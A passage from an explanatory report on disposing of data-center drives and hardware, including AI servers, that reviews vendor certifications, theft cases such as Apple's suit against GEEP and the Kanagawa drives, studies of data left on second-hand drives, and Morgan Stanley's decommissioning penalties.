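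The witness also needs to look at the fragments. i-SIGMA requires only that a vendor damage a hard drive until its platters won't engage, and a solid-state drive until nobody can use it. A snapped circuit board with whole chips on it could satisfy the second rule, so the contract has to specify the particle size and, for drives that held unreleased weights, require melting or incineration afterward.

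### Apple and GEEP

A certificate of destruction is worth little when the people who prepare it are involved in the theft, as a Canadian case shows. *The details on Apple's lawsuit against recycling processor* (Paben, 2020) uses court records to describe Apple's claim against GEEP Canada, an electronics recycler in Barrie, Ontario. A 2014 contract required GEEP to destroy each device within 45 days of receiving it and to give Apple certificates of destruction.

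Apple recorded the serial numbers of all the devices it sent to the recycler from January 2015 to December 2017. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Sues Canadian Recycling Firm for Reselling 100,000 Devices* lists 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and 19,277 watches. Apple later found that 103,845 of these devices, or 18 percent, were still connecting to cellular networks, according to ITPro's *Apple recycling partner accused of reselling over 100,000 devices*. The number still in use could be higher, because this count would have missed devices without a cellular connection.

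Apple alleges that GEEP employees moved devices to parts of the plant that the cameras didn't cover, altered records to account for the missing weight and shipped the devices out labeled as copper bearings. Apple's auditors found two bins of intact watches in one of these areas. GEEP then allegedly issued certificates of destruction for devices that buyers were using in China.

GEEP doesn't dispute the thefts, but it blames three "rogue employees" and says its directors knew nothing. Apple says managers told staff what to do and took kickbacks. It wants C$30 million in damages, C$1 million in punitive damages and the proceeds of the sales. In July 2020 GEEP filed its own claim against the three employees, who had all held management jobs, and against a scrap company that it says bought the devices. Paben reported the claims before any trial.

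Apple could uncover the scheme because it had its own list of serial numbers and its products contact a network when they are turned on. Drives don't contact a network, so an operator whose vendor resold them would have to find out some other way. The same article describes an earlier dispute in which Microsoft accused a Phoenix recycler of letting more than 70,000 Office key cards reach the black market instead of destroying them. The two companies settled in 2017.

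### The Kanagawa drives

In Japan, an honest customer brought the theft to light. Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo, rented drives for a shared server from a leasing company and returned them in April 2019, according to Nexus Decode's blog post *Kanagawa government hard disks swiped, sold online* (2019). The leasing company passed them to Broadlink, a Tokyo firm that was supposed to scrap them.

Instead, a Broadlink employee auctioned 18 of the drives online that summer. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the prefecture found out when a man who had bought nine of them got in touch. According to Nexus Decode, at least nine drives held a total of 27 TB of data, including tax notices that named people and companies.

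When the prefecture disclosed the breach in December, it had recovered nine drives and was still looking for the rest. It eventually recovered all 18, none of them encrypted, according to StorageNewsletter's *Kanagawa Prefectural Government Retrieves All Unencrypted Disk Drives Lost in Auction*, which describes the seller as a former employee by then. Japan Today reported an arrest. Someone could still have copied the drives before the prefecture recovered them.

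The prefecture contracted with the leasing company, which contracted with Broadlink. Erasing the drives before returning them, or encrypting them from the start, would have protected the data whatever happened to them afterward.

A similar chain failed in 2026. MLex's *Japan's Tokushima says drives with 460,000 personal data records likely destroyed* (2026) reports that two leased drives went missing after the work went to a subcontractor without the prefecture's approval. Tokushima believes someone probably destroyed the drives before the data was erased. That would be much better than the drives being auctioned, but the prefecture cannot confirm it.

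### NAID AAA, R2v3 and e-Stewards

Buyers often rely on certification to identify careful vendors. Of the main schemes, only NAID AAA is mainly about destroying data.

Vendors renew their NAID AAA certification every year. i-SIGMA uses independent security professionals to conduct scheduled audits every other year, and these auditors can also arrive unannounced.

R2v3 is the current version of a recycling standard run by the nonprofit SERI. SERI's *R2v3 The Next Evolution of the R2 Standard* (2021) puts reuse ahead of other ways of handling old electronics. According to the compliance blog The R2 Consultant, certificates last three years, with an audit every year.

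Basel Action Network, which campaigns against exports of electronic waste, developed the e-Stewards certification for electronics recyclers. The program's *Conformity Assurance* describes audits by accredited outside bodies, surprise inspections and GPS trackers that show whether equipment goes only to approved destinations.

| | NAID AAA | R2v3 | e-Stewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Secure destruction | Reuse and recycling | Where the waste ends up |
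| Data-security checks | Staff screening, custody, cameras, laboratory tests of erased drives | Erasure plan, a record for each device, sampling of erased drives | Requires NAID AAA, according to BitRaser |
| Scheduled audits | Every other year | Yearly, and one per cycle can be remote | By accredited certification bodies |
| Unannounced checks | Yes | Yes, on site or by reviewing records | Yes, and with trackers |

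NAID AAA audits test only a few erased drives. The auditor brings two drives that hold known data, watches the vendor erase at least one drive and picks two more from the vendor's finished stock. A laboratory then tries to recover data from all four, and the vendor loses its certificate if any data is recovered. Even if all four drives are clean, the vendor's failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

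R2v3 samples more drives but tests them less thoroughly. SERI's *Verifying the Effectiveness of the Data Sanitization Process* calls for checking 5 percent of erased devices, which can fall to 1 percent after a run of clean results. A vendor that erases 1,000 drives a week and finds no failures in one week's sample could still have a failure rate of about 6 percent with 5 percent sampling, or 26 percent with 1 percent sampling. The tester uses commercial recovery software, which can't reach the spare flash in a solid-state drive. A vendor's employee can do the test if someone else did the erasing.

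Video checks are even lighter. i-SIGMA requires 90 days of recordings, and its auditor reviews four two-minute samples. Those 8 minutes out of almost 130,000 are enough to show that the cameras work but very unlikely to catch a theft. SERI's *Understanding R2v3 Remote Surveillance Audits* describes a tour by video call in which the auditor must see every indoor and outdoor area, but GEEP's hidden bins suggest that an auditor on site, free to open any door, is better.

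R2v3 also lets a vendor stop tracking equipment at the first R2-certified company downstream. If that company sells to a broker, the vendor may not know where the drives went.

The first time an auditor finds a breach of one of i-SIGMA's most serious rules, the fine is $1,000, less than the assumed $4,000 price of one large drive. Two such breaches in the same audit lead to a new audit within 90 days, and vendors that can't comply eventually lose the certificate.

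The failure rate of certified firms is hard to establish because certification schemes publicize successes. Resource Recycling relayed an e-Stewards announcement that 18 processors had passed surprise inspections and secret tracker tests in 2021 and 2022, but the failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many were tested.

Basel Action Network's *Following the Smoke* (2025) raises doubts about oversight of the trade. The group investigated ten U.S. companies that it says shipped more than 10,000 containers of old electronics between January 2023 and February 2025, mostly to Malaysia, and it called for reviews of certification, according to Resource Recycling. The group developed the e-Stewards certification, so it has an interest in finding fault with other schemes. Its study was about waste and did not test for data, but an operator would find it almost impossible to trace a drive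 in one of those containers.

### Shredding working drives or reusing them

SERI treats reuse as a core principle. According to the OCP specification for L.O.C.K., however, the largest cloud companies destroy drives by default before they leave the building. Both policies are reasonable because they address different concerns.

Those who favor shredding argue that nobody can easily confirm that a solid-state drive erased everything, and that a drive worth a few thousand dollars is a small loss next to a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. Those who favor reuse reply that encryption and a purge command together make recovery very unlikely, and that most drives never held anything so valuable. They also object to scrapping equipment that works. Some consumer repair advocates said the GEEP case showed that Apple wanted to destroy devices that other people could have used.

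The argument that destroying hardware is wasteful is weaker for an AI server's drives than for the rest of the machine. If a server weighs 140 kg and its ten drives weigh 150 grams each, the drives are about 1 percent of the total weight. An operator can destroy them and still put the other 99 percent back into use. Storage servers are different because drives make up much of their value.

Shredding also carries a security risk when an outside vendor does it. Apple acknowledged that even damaged devices can be worth a great deal on the gray market, and working drives can be too. A vendor's employee who is told to shred drives can make money by selling them instead, as the Kanagawa seller did. An operator can remove most of the danger by purging or destroying drives before the vendor collects them. If someone then steals an erased drive, the operator loses money, but the data is already gone.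 Sending readable drives away for shredding is the worst option, because it gives up their resale value and still exposes the data.

### What retired accelerators are worth

Accelerators change the financial side of disposal because they make up most of a server's cost. Used prices vary with the age of the chip, its warranty and how scarce new ones are, so the table shows three assumed recovery rates, each applied to both accelerators and drives. It uses $30,000 for a new accelerator and $1,000 for a new drive.

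| Share of original price recovered | Eight accelerators | Ten drives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $24,000 | $1,000 |
| 30 percent | $72,000 | $3,000 |
| 50 percent | $120,000 | $5,000 |

At any of these rates, destroying the drives gives up only 4 percent of the combined value, so even an operator under pressure to recover money from old servers can afford to destroy the drives.

A vendor may buy the equipment outright or sell it on the operator's behalf and share the proceeds. Selling on the operator's behalf can bring in more money, but the servers spend longer in the vendor's warehouse. R2v3 gives vendors up to a year to process equipment for reuse, and newer chips may lower its price in that time. SERI also certifies brokers that arrange sales without handling the equipment, so a server could go straight from the data center to a buyer the operator has never heard of.

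The built-in storage and the buyer's identity both need checking before the sale. SERI's *R2v3 Formal Interpretation #1.0* (2022) requires erasure software that records a result for each device, and SERI doesn't count a factory reset as erasure. A BMC that offers only a reset therefore has to be removed before the server leaves. The buyer's identity matters because U.S. export rules restrict where the most capable accelerators can go. Photographs of a buyer's warehouse aren't enough, given the alleged use of dummy servers in the export case.

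### Auditing a vendor

An operator can test a vendor with its own records and a few planted items:

1. **Check the certificate's scope.** NAID AAA covers particular locations and services, and i-SIGMA publishes each vendor's status. A certificate for shredding hard drives doesn't cover erasing solid-state ones.
2. **Keep a private list.** Staff scan every serial number before pickup but give the vendor only the count. The vendor sends back its own list, and staff compare the two. A vendor that never sees the operator's list can't copy it onto a certificate.
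3. **Seal and count the load together.** The driver and a member of staff both sign for the seal numbers, and the vendor photographs the intact seals on arrival.
4. **Plant test items.** Drives that hold harmless, recognizable data show whether erasure works if the operator can buy or take them back afterward. Trackers hidden in empty servers show where equipment goes.
5. **Visit without notice.** Staff pick several serial numbers and ask to see the matching drives, or the video of their destruction, before the 90 days of recordings run out. They also look at areas without cameras and compare outgoing loads with their labels.
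6. **Approve every subcontractor.** The contract names each company that may touch the equipment, including carriers, and bars them from passing the work on.

How many test items the operator needs depends on how much a dishonest vendor steals:

chance that at least one test item goes astray = 1 − (1 − share stolen)^(number of test items)

If thieves took 18 percent of items at random, as Apple's figures suggest for GEEP, ten test items would have an 86 percent chance of exposing them. If they took 1 percent, ten items would have only a 10 percent chance, and 100 items would have a 63 percent chance. Thieves choose what looks valuable, so the test items should resemble the best equipment on the pallet.

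An operator that wants a stricter contract can borrow from the rules that i-SIGMA applies to sensitive Australian government media. Under those rules, vendors make dedicated trips, count the containers at loading, unloading and the shredder, and destroy everything the same day. The customer may follow the truck and watch.

The rule on subcontractors needs the most attention, because i-SIGMA lets certified vendors use uncertified ones if they tell the customer in writing. That notice may be a line on a receipt that nobody reads. Morgan Stanley's disposal failures began with a moving company it had hired itself, so the operator should apply the same test to its own contractors. If the equipment is leased, the leasing company needs to accept these terms before the lease starts, because it will choose the disposal firm when the equipment is returned.

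## What researchers find on second-hand drives

An operator can audit its own disposal vendor, but outsiders can run a simpler test by buying used equipment and checking what data is still on it. Researchers have done this for more than twenty years, mostly with hard drives from ordinary computers.

### The MIT drives

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, two graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used drives from eBay and other sellers for less than $1,000 and published their results in 2003. Of the 129 drives that worked, only 12 had been properly sanitized, and 28 showed little attempt to erase anything, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*.

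The most common mistake was relying on formatting to erase data. Roughly 60 percent of the disks had been formatted before they were sold, but formatting mainly writes a new, empty index. Garfinkel (2004), in *Remembrance of Data Passed*, calculated that formatting a 10 GB drive wrote to only 0.11 percent of its sectors, the small units in which a drive stores data. The students therefore read every block of each drive and recovered files the computer no longer listed. One formatted drive held more than 5,000 credit card numbers.

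By 2004 Garfinkel had 235 drives, 176 of them readable. He had found 11 that were successfully wiped and contained nothing but zeros, and eight of those came from a single eBay seller.

He also traced some drives back to their owners. One came from a Chicago bank's cash machine and held a year of transactions with more than 3,000 card numbers. The bank had hired a contractor to upgrade its machines, and the contractor had hired a subcontractor. Both the bank and the contractor assumed someone would sanitize the disks, but the contract didn't specify how. A large electronics manufacturer had a policy of clearing drives, but its staff apparently used the format command. A biotech startup had closed and got rid of its computers without thinking about their contents.

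### Surveys in five countries

From 2005, the telecommunications company BT and several universities in Britain, Australia and the United States repeated the test every year. *The 2008 Analysis of Information Remaining on Disks Offered for Sale* (Jones, Dardick and colleagues, 2009) covers 338 disks from auctions, computer fairs and eBay. The buyers mostly bought in small lots so that no seller would dominate the sample, and the researchers received each disk with only a number on it. The researchers used tools similar to ordinary undelete programs, which need little skill.

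| Where they bought the disks | Disks | Readable | Share of readable disks wiped | Share of unwiped disks that identified an organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 160 | 87 | 31% | 48% |
| North America | 63 | 56 | 5% | 21% |
| France | 44 | 22 | 41% | 38% |
| Australia | 43 | 37 | 34% | 60% |
| Germany | 28 | 17 | 53% | 25% |

The paper's conclusion gives the share of wiped disks as 36 percent, but the counts for the five countries add up to 61 wiped disks out of 219 readable ones, or 28 percent. The lower figure is safer to cite because it can be checked against the counts.

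About a third of the disks didn't work, and the researchers left them out of the results. Jones and colleagues think many of these probably still hold all the data they had when they failed. Data centers send failed drives for disposal more often than working ones, so the surveys provide little information about the riskiest group.

Martin, Jones and Alzaabi (2016), in *The 2016 Analysis of Information Remaining on Computer Hard Disks*, used the same method on 40 disks from computer and phone shops in the United Arab Emirates. Of the 33 they could read, seven were clean and 20 held data that identified a person. They also found malware on 17, so a used drive can endanger its buyer as well as its former owner.

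### Server drives at Australian auctions

The closest published match to data-center equipment is a 2008 study of 48 cases, mostly the SCSI drives then common in servers, which the researchers bought at online auctions and at auctions in Perth. Valli and Woodward (2012), in *The 2008 Australian study of remnant data*, describe what they found:

- Four unformatted drives from a mining company held the control software for its processing plant, with administrators' usernames and passwords.
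- Three formatted drives came from a firm that provided IT support to banks. They still held network diagrams and the procedures staff used to log in remotely.
- A 1.8 TB array from a chemical supplier held its ordering system and website, with files less than three weeks old.
- A server sold as unable to boot came from a pension fund and held administrators' passwords and network details.

No drive in the study cost more than $85. Some sellers advertised that their drives came from banks, insurers or mining companies, which would help a thief choose which ones to buy.

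Valli and Woodward don't give the share of drives that were properly erased, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Several of these cases also appear in the 2009 paper by Jones and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. Valli and Woodward suspect that some organizations relied on disposal companies to do the erasing, but they didn't trace the drives to find out.

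### Tests by companies with something to sell

Companies that recover or erase data have run similar tests. Dark Reading's *Data That Haunts You* describes 70 supposedly clean drives that the forensics firm Fulcrum Inquiry bought at trade shows, on eBay and elsewhere. Only 33 percent were properly wiped, and 62 percent held sensitive information. Blancco bought 200 drives from eBay and Craigslist in 2016 and reported that 78 percent held recoverable data, 11 percent held company data and 10 percent were securely wiped, according to *Study*, a Slashdot post by itwbennett. Secure Data Recovery's *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives* puts the properly sanitized share at 30.7 percent.

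These companies profit when people worry about old drives, but their results fall in roughly the same range as the universities', from 9 percent at MIT to 28 percent in the five-country survey. Commercial interests were also involved in the university surveys, since BT and Sims Lifecycle Services, which handles retired equipment, paid for the disks.

Counts of recovered files are less useful, because a single drive full of cached web pages can raise the total without exposing anything important. O&O Software's *Data Data Everywhere 2005* (2005) reports more than 3.3 million restored files, up from 590,000 the year before, but most were web pages and images.

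### Corporate routers

The security company ESET bought 18 used enterprise routers made by Cisco, Fortinet and Juniper. SecurityWeek reports that nine still had their complete configuration and only five had been properly wiped. The former owners included a technology company and a telecommunications firm, each with more than 10,000 employees. ESET (2023) reports that over 56 percent of the devices held sensitive data, which matches nine of 16 devices rather than nine of 18.

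Help Net Security's *Researchers discover sensitive corporate data on decommissioned routers* reports that all nine routers contained scrambled passwords or credentials for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into a company's systems. All nine also contained information identifying the former owner. Eight contained the keys that routers use to recognize each other, and four had credentials for connecting to other networks as a trusted party.

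ESET tried to warn the former owners, but some didn't respond. An old password is a risk until someone changes it, and the staff who would do that may not know the device was sold with its settings. Forensics Wiki's *Residual data on used equipment* describes a second-hand Cisco VPN device that still had a British local council's full configuration, and the council hadn't deactivated it.

### Medical records at a flea market, and used parts sold as new

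In 2025 Robert Polet, a Dutch computer hobbyist, bought five 500 GB hard drives for €5 each at a flea market beside Weelde airport in Belgium. According to NL Times, they were full of Dutch patients' prescriptions, addresses, birth dates and citizen service numbers from 2011 to 2019. He went back and bought the seller's other ten. ITPro puts the records at 15 GB and names the source as Nortade ICT Solutions, a defunct company that wrote software for the healthcare sector. Nobody has explained how the drives reached the market. Much of the story rests on Polet's own account to the Dutch broadcaster Omroep Brabant, including his statement that the healthcare organization told him the data came from an IT company that no longer exists. The same failure occurred at the biotech startup in Garfinkel's study more than twenty years earlier.

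Used parts and complete devices can also be resold as new. Schneider and colleagues tested 614 low-cost USB drives for their 2025 paper, although the largest batch, of 500, dates from 2018. Some drives contained recycled chips that held old data, but no outward sign they checked, such as price, capacity or manufacturer, reliably predicted which ones. *Buy it Now, Track Me Later* (2025) matched photos in eBay listings against location records for Wi-Fi access points. About 8 percent of some 13,000 devices had been in operation before sellers listed them as "new" or "open box". That study didn't examine stored data, but an operator that buys spare parts from a broker should check them as if they were used.

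### The results side by side

The percentages below refer to working devices, except for the two companies' tests, which give a share of all the drives.

| Study | Devices | Source | Properly erased | What the rest exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat, in MIT News | 158 hard drives, 129 working | eBay and other sellers | 12 (9%) | Over 5,000 card numbers on one drive |
| Jones and colleagues | 338 hard disks, 219 working | Auctions, fairs and eBay in five countries | 61 (28%) | 62 identified an organization, 55 a person |
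| Martin and colleagues | 40 hard disks, 33 working | Shops in the United Arab Emirates | 7 (21%) | 20 identified a person, 9 an organization |
| Fulcrum Inquiry, in Dark Reading | 70 hard drives | Trade shows, eBay and elsewhere | 33% | 62% held sensitive information |
| Blancco, as itwbennett summarizes it | 200 drives | eBay and Craigslist | 10% | 11% held company data |
| ESET, in SecurityWeek | 18 corporate routers | Second-hand sellers | 5 (28%) | 9 held a complete configuration |

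### How far the samples can be trusted

Small samples leave wide margins. For a random sample, the margin at 95 percent confidence is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of devices)

The margin of error for ESET's result, nine routers out of 18, is 23 percentage points either way, so the true share could be from about a quarter to three quarters. For the 219 readable disks in the five-country survey, the margin is 6 points. But neither sample was random, and drives from the same seller tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.

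Buying drives second-hand also biases the results in both directions. The studies overstate how often disposal fails overall, because shredded drives never go on sale and the largest cloud companies shred theirs by default. They can also understate it, because a reseller may wipe a drive that its owner forgot to erase. *In The Wild Residual Data Research and Privacy* (Glisson, Blyth and colleagues, 2016) reviews six of these studies and warns that intermediaries may have altered devices before the researchers got them.

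The reported failure rate also depends on the definition used, even for the same set of drives. Garfinkel and Shelat did not find proper sanitization on 117 of their 129 working drives, or 91 percent. Lawrence Journal-World's *Discarded drives create privacy concerns* reports that 69 of the drives, or 53 percent, had recoverable files, and that 49, or 38 percent, had significant personal information. The hard-disk surveys also read drives through their normal connection, so finding no data this way on a solid-state drive would be weaker evidence that it had been erased.

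### Whether disposal has improved

Jones and colleagues saw slow improvement between 2005 and 2008. The share of readable British disks that were properly wiped rose from 16 to 31 percent. Across all the disks surveyed, the share of unwiped disks that identified a person fell from 59 to 37 percent, which they suggested might mean that home users had become more careful. That is weaker evidence, because the 2005 survey covered only the United Kingdom and the later ones added countries such as the United States, where few disks identified anyone. In Britain alone, the share fell only from 59 to 53 percent.

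The figures after 2008 don't support a trend. Blancco's 10 percent in 2016 is close to MIT's 9 percent in 2003, but the two tests used different sellers and definitions. Nobody appears to have repeated the same method on the same market for long enough to show a lasting change. Encryption has also become more common, and these tools can't read a locked, encrypted drive even if nobody wiped it.

### What this means for AI hardware

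No published study appears to cover data left on resold AI servers, enterprise solid-state drives or accelerators. The only study of server drives is from 2008, and the drives whose size it reports held 36 to 146 GB each. The percentages above therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of drives that leave an AI data center with readable data.

The mistakes are more likely to carry over to AI hardware than the percentages, because the mistakes didn't depend on the type of computer. People trusted a command that didn't erase the data, left the job to a subcontractor or worked for a company that was closing. An AI startup that fails could leave racks of servers to creditors after the staff who knew what was on them have gone. Storing the drives' encryption keys in an external key manager would help, because one person could then destroy the keys in an afternoon, even if nobody had time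 to erase the drives.

At the Australian auctions, the chemical supplier's array and the mining company's four drives each sold as a set. Striping doesn't protect data from someone who buys the whole set, so an operator that sells storage drives should at least split each array between different buyers, as well as purging the drives.

Sellers can also overlook drives inside equipment. Crawford (2021) had heard of a server that someone "sanitized" and sold with several drives still inside, because the manufacturer had put extra drive bays at the back. The story is second-hand, but checking the number of drives against the parts inventory before a server leaves takes little effort.

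The routers ESET studied are the most similar of these devices to the switches, DPUs and BMCs in an AI data center. If a site retired 100 switches and half kept their configuration, as in ESET's small sample, 50 sets of credentials would leave the site. ESET recommends following the manufacturer's instructions for clearing a device before it leaves the premises. An operator should also change every password and key the device held, so that any left on it no longer work.

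Even a fairly small study of AI hardware could be useful. If researchers bought 300 used enterprise solid-state drives at random, examined their chips and found no readable data, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of such drives still hold readable data. Getting a fair sample would be harder, because a few large resellers may handle much of the supply.

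## Penalties for failed decommissioning

Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, closed two data centers in 2016 and disposed of thousands of devices without making sure they had been erased. It later paid a total of about $170 million to a bank regulator, the SEC, six states and, in a lawsuit settlement, its customers. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) describes the decommissioning almost step by step.

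### The moving company

The job covered about 4,900 devices from the data centers in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio, including 53 storage arrays with a total of about 1,000 hard drives. A moving company bid for the work together with an IT disposal firm. Under the 2014 contract, the disposal firm would wipe or degauss the devices and resell them. Morgan Stanley would get 60 to 70 percent of the proceeds, along with inventories and certificates of destruction. But the bank formally approved only the moving company, which it knew had no expertise in destroying data.

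At first the disposal firm tracked each device in a database that the bank could have checked at any time, but nobody at the bank did. Early in the job, the moving company stopped using that firm and began selling unwiped drives to a second one without telling the bank. The second firm could have destroyed the data, but it believed the drives were already wiped and resold them.

The bank missed several signs of the change. The database entries and certificates of destruction stopped. The bank apparently never asked for its share of the resale money, and it kept paying the moving company for wiping that nobody was doing. The second firm issued "certificates of indemnification" on its own letterhead, in which it said only that it had taken possession of the drives and accepted the risk of loss. The moving company emailed these to the bank as certificates of destruction, and the bank didn't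 review them.

In October 2017 an IT consultant in Oklahoma told the bank that he had bought some of the drives on an auction site and could read its data. The bank bought them back, and in June 2021 it recovered another 14 drives from a later buyer. Thirteen of those 14 held a total of at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. When the SEC issued its order in 2022, most of the drives were still missing.

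The arrays striped data across their drives, and the bank's policies warned against moving several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The movers left the drives in their shelves, and the second firm sold them that way. Striping did not make the drives safe to lose, because the 14 that were recovered held an average of about 10,000 pieces of personal information each.

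### The missing branch devices

Morgan Stanley's branch offices had small devices that stored fragments of recently opened documents so that staff could reach them faster. The bank retired about 500 of these in 2019. In February 2020 it realized that four were missing, and in a wider inventory in 2021 it couldn't locate another 38.

All 42 devices may have held unencrypted customer data. They could encrypt their contents, but the bank didn't turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the manufacturer's software meant that only newly written data was encrypted, so older files stayed readable. NIST's condition that encryption must be on from first use is meant for cases like this.

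### What Morgan Stanley paid

| Authority or claimant | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, 2020 | $60 million | Unsafe or unsound practices, and noncompliance with the federal security guidelines for banks |
| SEC, 2022 | $35 million | Violations of the Safeguards Rule and the Disposal Rule |
| Customers' class action, 2022 | $60 million fund, plus at least $8.2 million in costs | A settlement with no finding of liability |
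| Six states, 2023 | $6.5 million | Inadequate vendor controls and hardware inventories |

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) covers both failures. The OCC found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks of the 2016 closures or of using subcontractors, and had not kept an appropriate inventory of the customer data on the devices. It considered the 2019 problems similar and treated the two failures together as a pattern of misconduct. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings of the OCC or the SEC. The SEC called the violations willful, which here means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

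The customers' claims included negligence and breach of fiduciary duty (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval*, 2021). Morgan Stanley replied that nobody had shown that a buyer had misused the data (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Final Approval*, 2022). The settlement paid for at least two years of fraud monitoring and up to $10,000 per person for losses traceable to the incidents. The judge approved it but cut the lawyers' fees from the roughly $20 million they had requested to $13.6 million (Perera, *Class Attys Get Reduced Fees In $60M Morgan Stanley Deal*, 2022). An objector had argued that fraud monitoring was worth little to people who mostly had it already, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented her (*In re Morgan Stanley Data Security Litigation*, 2022).

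The SEC says the bank notified about 15 million customers, while the New Jersey Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023) says the incidents compromised the information of 3.37 million people nationwide. Neither explains the gap, but the bank may have warned more people than the states thought had their data exposed.

The three official payments and the class settlement total $169.7 million, or about $170,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 drives in the arrays. The true figure per drive is lower because some of the money covers the branch devices, but witnessing the destruction of each drive would have cost a few dollars.

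The six-state agreement is the most useful of these documents for an operator writing its own rules. Under the Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), Morgan Stanley must:

- destroy data-bearing equipment on site where possible
- encrypt personal information to the extent feasible, and have its security chief approve any alternative in writing
- keep a hardware inventory with each item's owner, location and serial number, and record the reason for any gap
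- assess each disposal vendor every year, in writing
- make vendors pass its security requirements on to subcontractors, and forbid them to resell or donate hardware that holds personal information

These terms protect consumers' personal information. An operator could apply the same list to weights by changing one definition.

### A leased photocopier and a hospital's drives

Affinity Health Plan, a nonprofit American health insurer, returned several leased photocopiers without erasing their hard drives. CBS bought one of them for an investigation, found patient information on it and told the insurer, according to Perkins Coie (2013), a law firm. Affinity reported the breach in April 2010 and agreed in August 2013 to pay $1,215,780. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the copiers had exposed the records of up to 344,579 people.

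HHS also found that Affinity had never assessed the risk of storing patient data on copier drives and had no working policy for disposing of them, according to Haynes Boone's *Settlement for Breach of HIPAA Privacy Protections Costs Health Plan $1.2 Million*. The settlement required the insurer to use its best efforts to get the drives back.

In the British case, a contractor stole the drives. Brighton and Sussex University Hospitals, a public hospital trust, needed to destroy about 1,000 hard drives in 2010. Its IT provider gave the job to an individual subcontractor, who took at least 252 drives out of the hospital, according to The Independent's *Big fine for NHS trust over data leak*. Most of those ended up for sale online. They held details of tens of thousands of patients and staff, including some patients' HIV treatment. The trust found out after someone bought four of the drives,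 according to Winston & Strawn's *U.K. ICO Fines Health Agency $498,300 for Data Security Failures* (2012).

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, fined the trust £325,000 for a serious breach of the Data Protection Act. That was the largest fine it had issued since gaining the power in 2010, according to the ICO's *NHS Trust fined £325,000 following data breach* (2012). Out-Law News reported that the trust said it couldn't afford the fine and would appeal, but Winston & Strawn wrote on June 21, 2012 that the trust had agreed to pay.

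### Failures the regulators found repeatedly

**Missing or incomplete inventories.** Morgan Stanley used the same moving company to empty its New York City data center in 2016 and has no adequate record of how many devices the company removed or what data they held. Affinity left its copiers' drives out of its risk assessment. An AI operator could similarly leave out a DPU or a BMC, since neither looks like a storage device.

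Even a careful list can fail if the two sides record different numbers. When the moving company destroyed 244 drives from Weehawken, New Jersey, in 2017, the serial numbers on its certificate didn't match the bank's because each drive had more than one. The drives were already destroyed, so the bank had to confirm with the manufacturers that they were its own. Before the first pickup, an operator should agree with its vendor on which number to scan.

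Morgan Stanley and the Brighton trust both relied on unqualified vendors that nobody supervised. Morgan Stanley reviewed its moving company every year, but it lowered its rating of the remaining risk from "moderate" in 2015 and 2016 to "low" in May 2017, two months after learning of problems with the company's records. In its 2016 and 2017 reviews, it also stated that no important subcontractor was involved. In Brighton, the trust's drives passed from its IT provider to a single person.

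Morgan Stanley accepted documents about the destruction of its tapes without checking them. Its only evidence that 8,000 backup tapes from one of the data centers were destroyed is an email from the second firm, which the bank had never approved. The firm wrote in January 2018 that another subcontractor had incinerated the tapes in June 2016. The bank had certificates for another 32,000 tapes, but they didn't give the method of destruction. The state investigators also found that the bank had failed to check whether its vendors were meeting their contracts.

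Morgan Stanley left the available encryption on its branch devices switched off. Operators can make a similar mistake by never setting the lock on a self-encrypting drive.

Morgan Stanley learned of the problem in October 2017 but did not begin notifying customers until July 2020. It notified people affected by the 2016 closures only because the OCC directed it to, though it voluntarily notified those affected by the branch devices.

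Morgan Stanley found the missing branch devices through its own checks, but outsiders with a used machine or drive exposed the losses at Affinity, at Brighton and from Morgan Stanley's data centers. Regulators would not have learned of similar losses that nobody noticed. None of the penalties depended on proof that a criminal had used the data.

### The legal duties behind the penalties

All of these authorities enforced rules about personal data. The SEC's Safeguards Rule requires brokers and investment advisers to adopt written policies that reasonably protect customer records. Its Disposal Rule requires them to take reasonable measures against unauthorized access when disposing of information from consumer reports, such as credit checks. Neither rule prescribes an erasure method, so the SEC judged whether the firm's precautions were reasonable. In 2024 the SEC added a general requirement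 that firms notify affected customers within 30 days of learning of a breach. The OCC relied on separate guidelines for banks, which also cover oversight of service providers.

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, applies to insurers, hospitals and contractors that handle patient data for them. Its Security Rule requires policies for disposing of electronic media and for removing data before reuse. A cloud company that stores patient records normally has to sign a contract accepting these duties. They can cover failed drives from an AI server that processes those records.

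The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk and names encryption as one possible measure. A company that hires a disposal vendor to handle personal data must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees and sign a written contract with it. The vendor needs the company's authorization before hiring a subcontractor, and must delete or return the data when the work ends. The company must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

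Fines for breaching these GDPR duties can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The limit doubles for breaching the regulation's basic principle of security. A company with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €400 million under the lower limit or €800 million under the higher one, far more than the £325,000 that Brighton paid under the older British law. When setting a fine, regulators consider the seriousness of the breach and any efforts to limit the damage.

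### If the drive held only model weights

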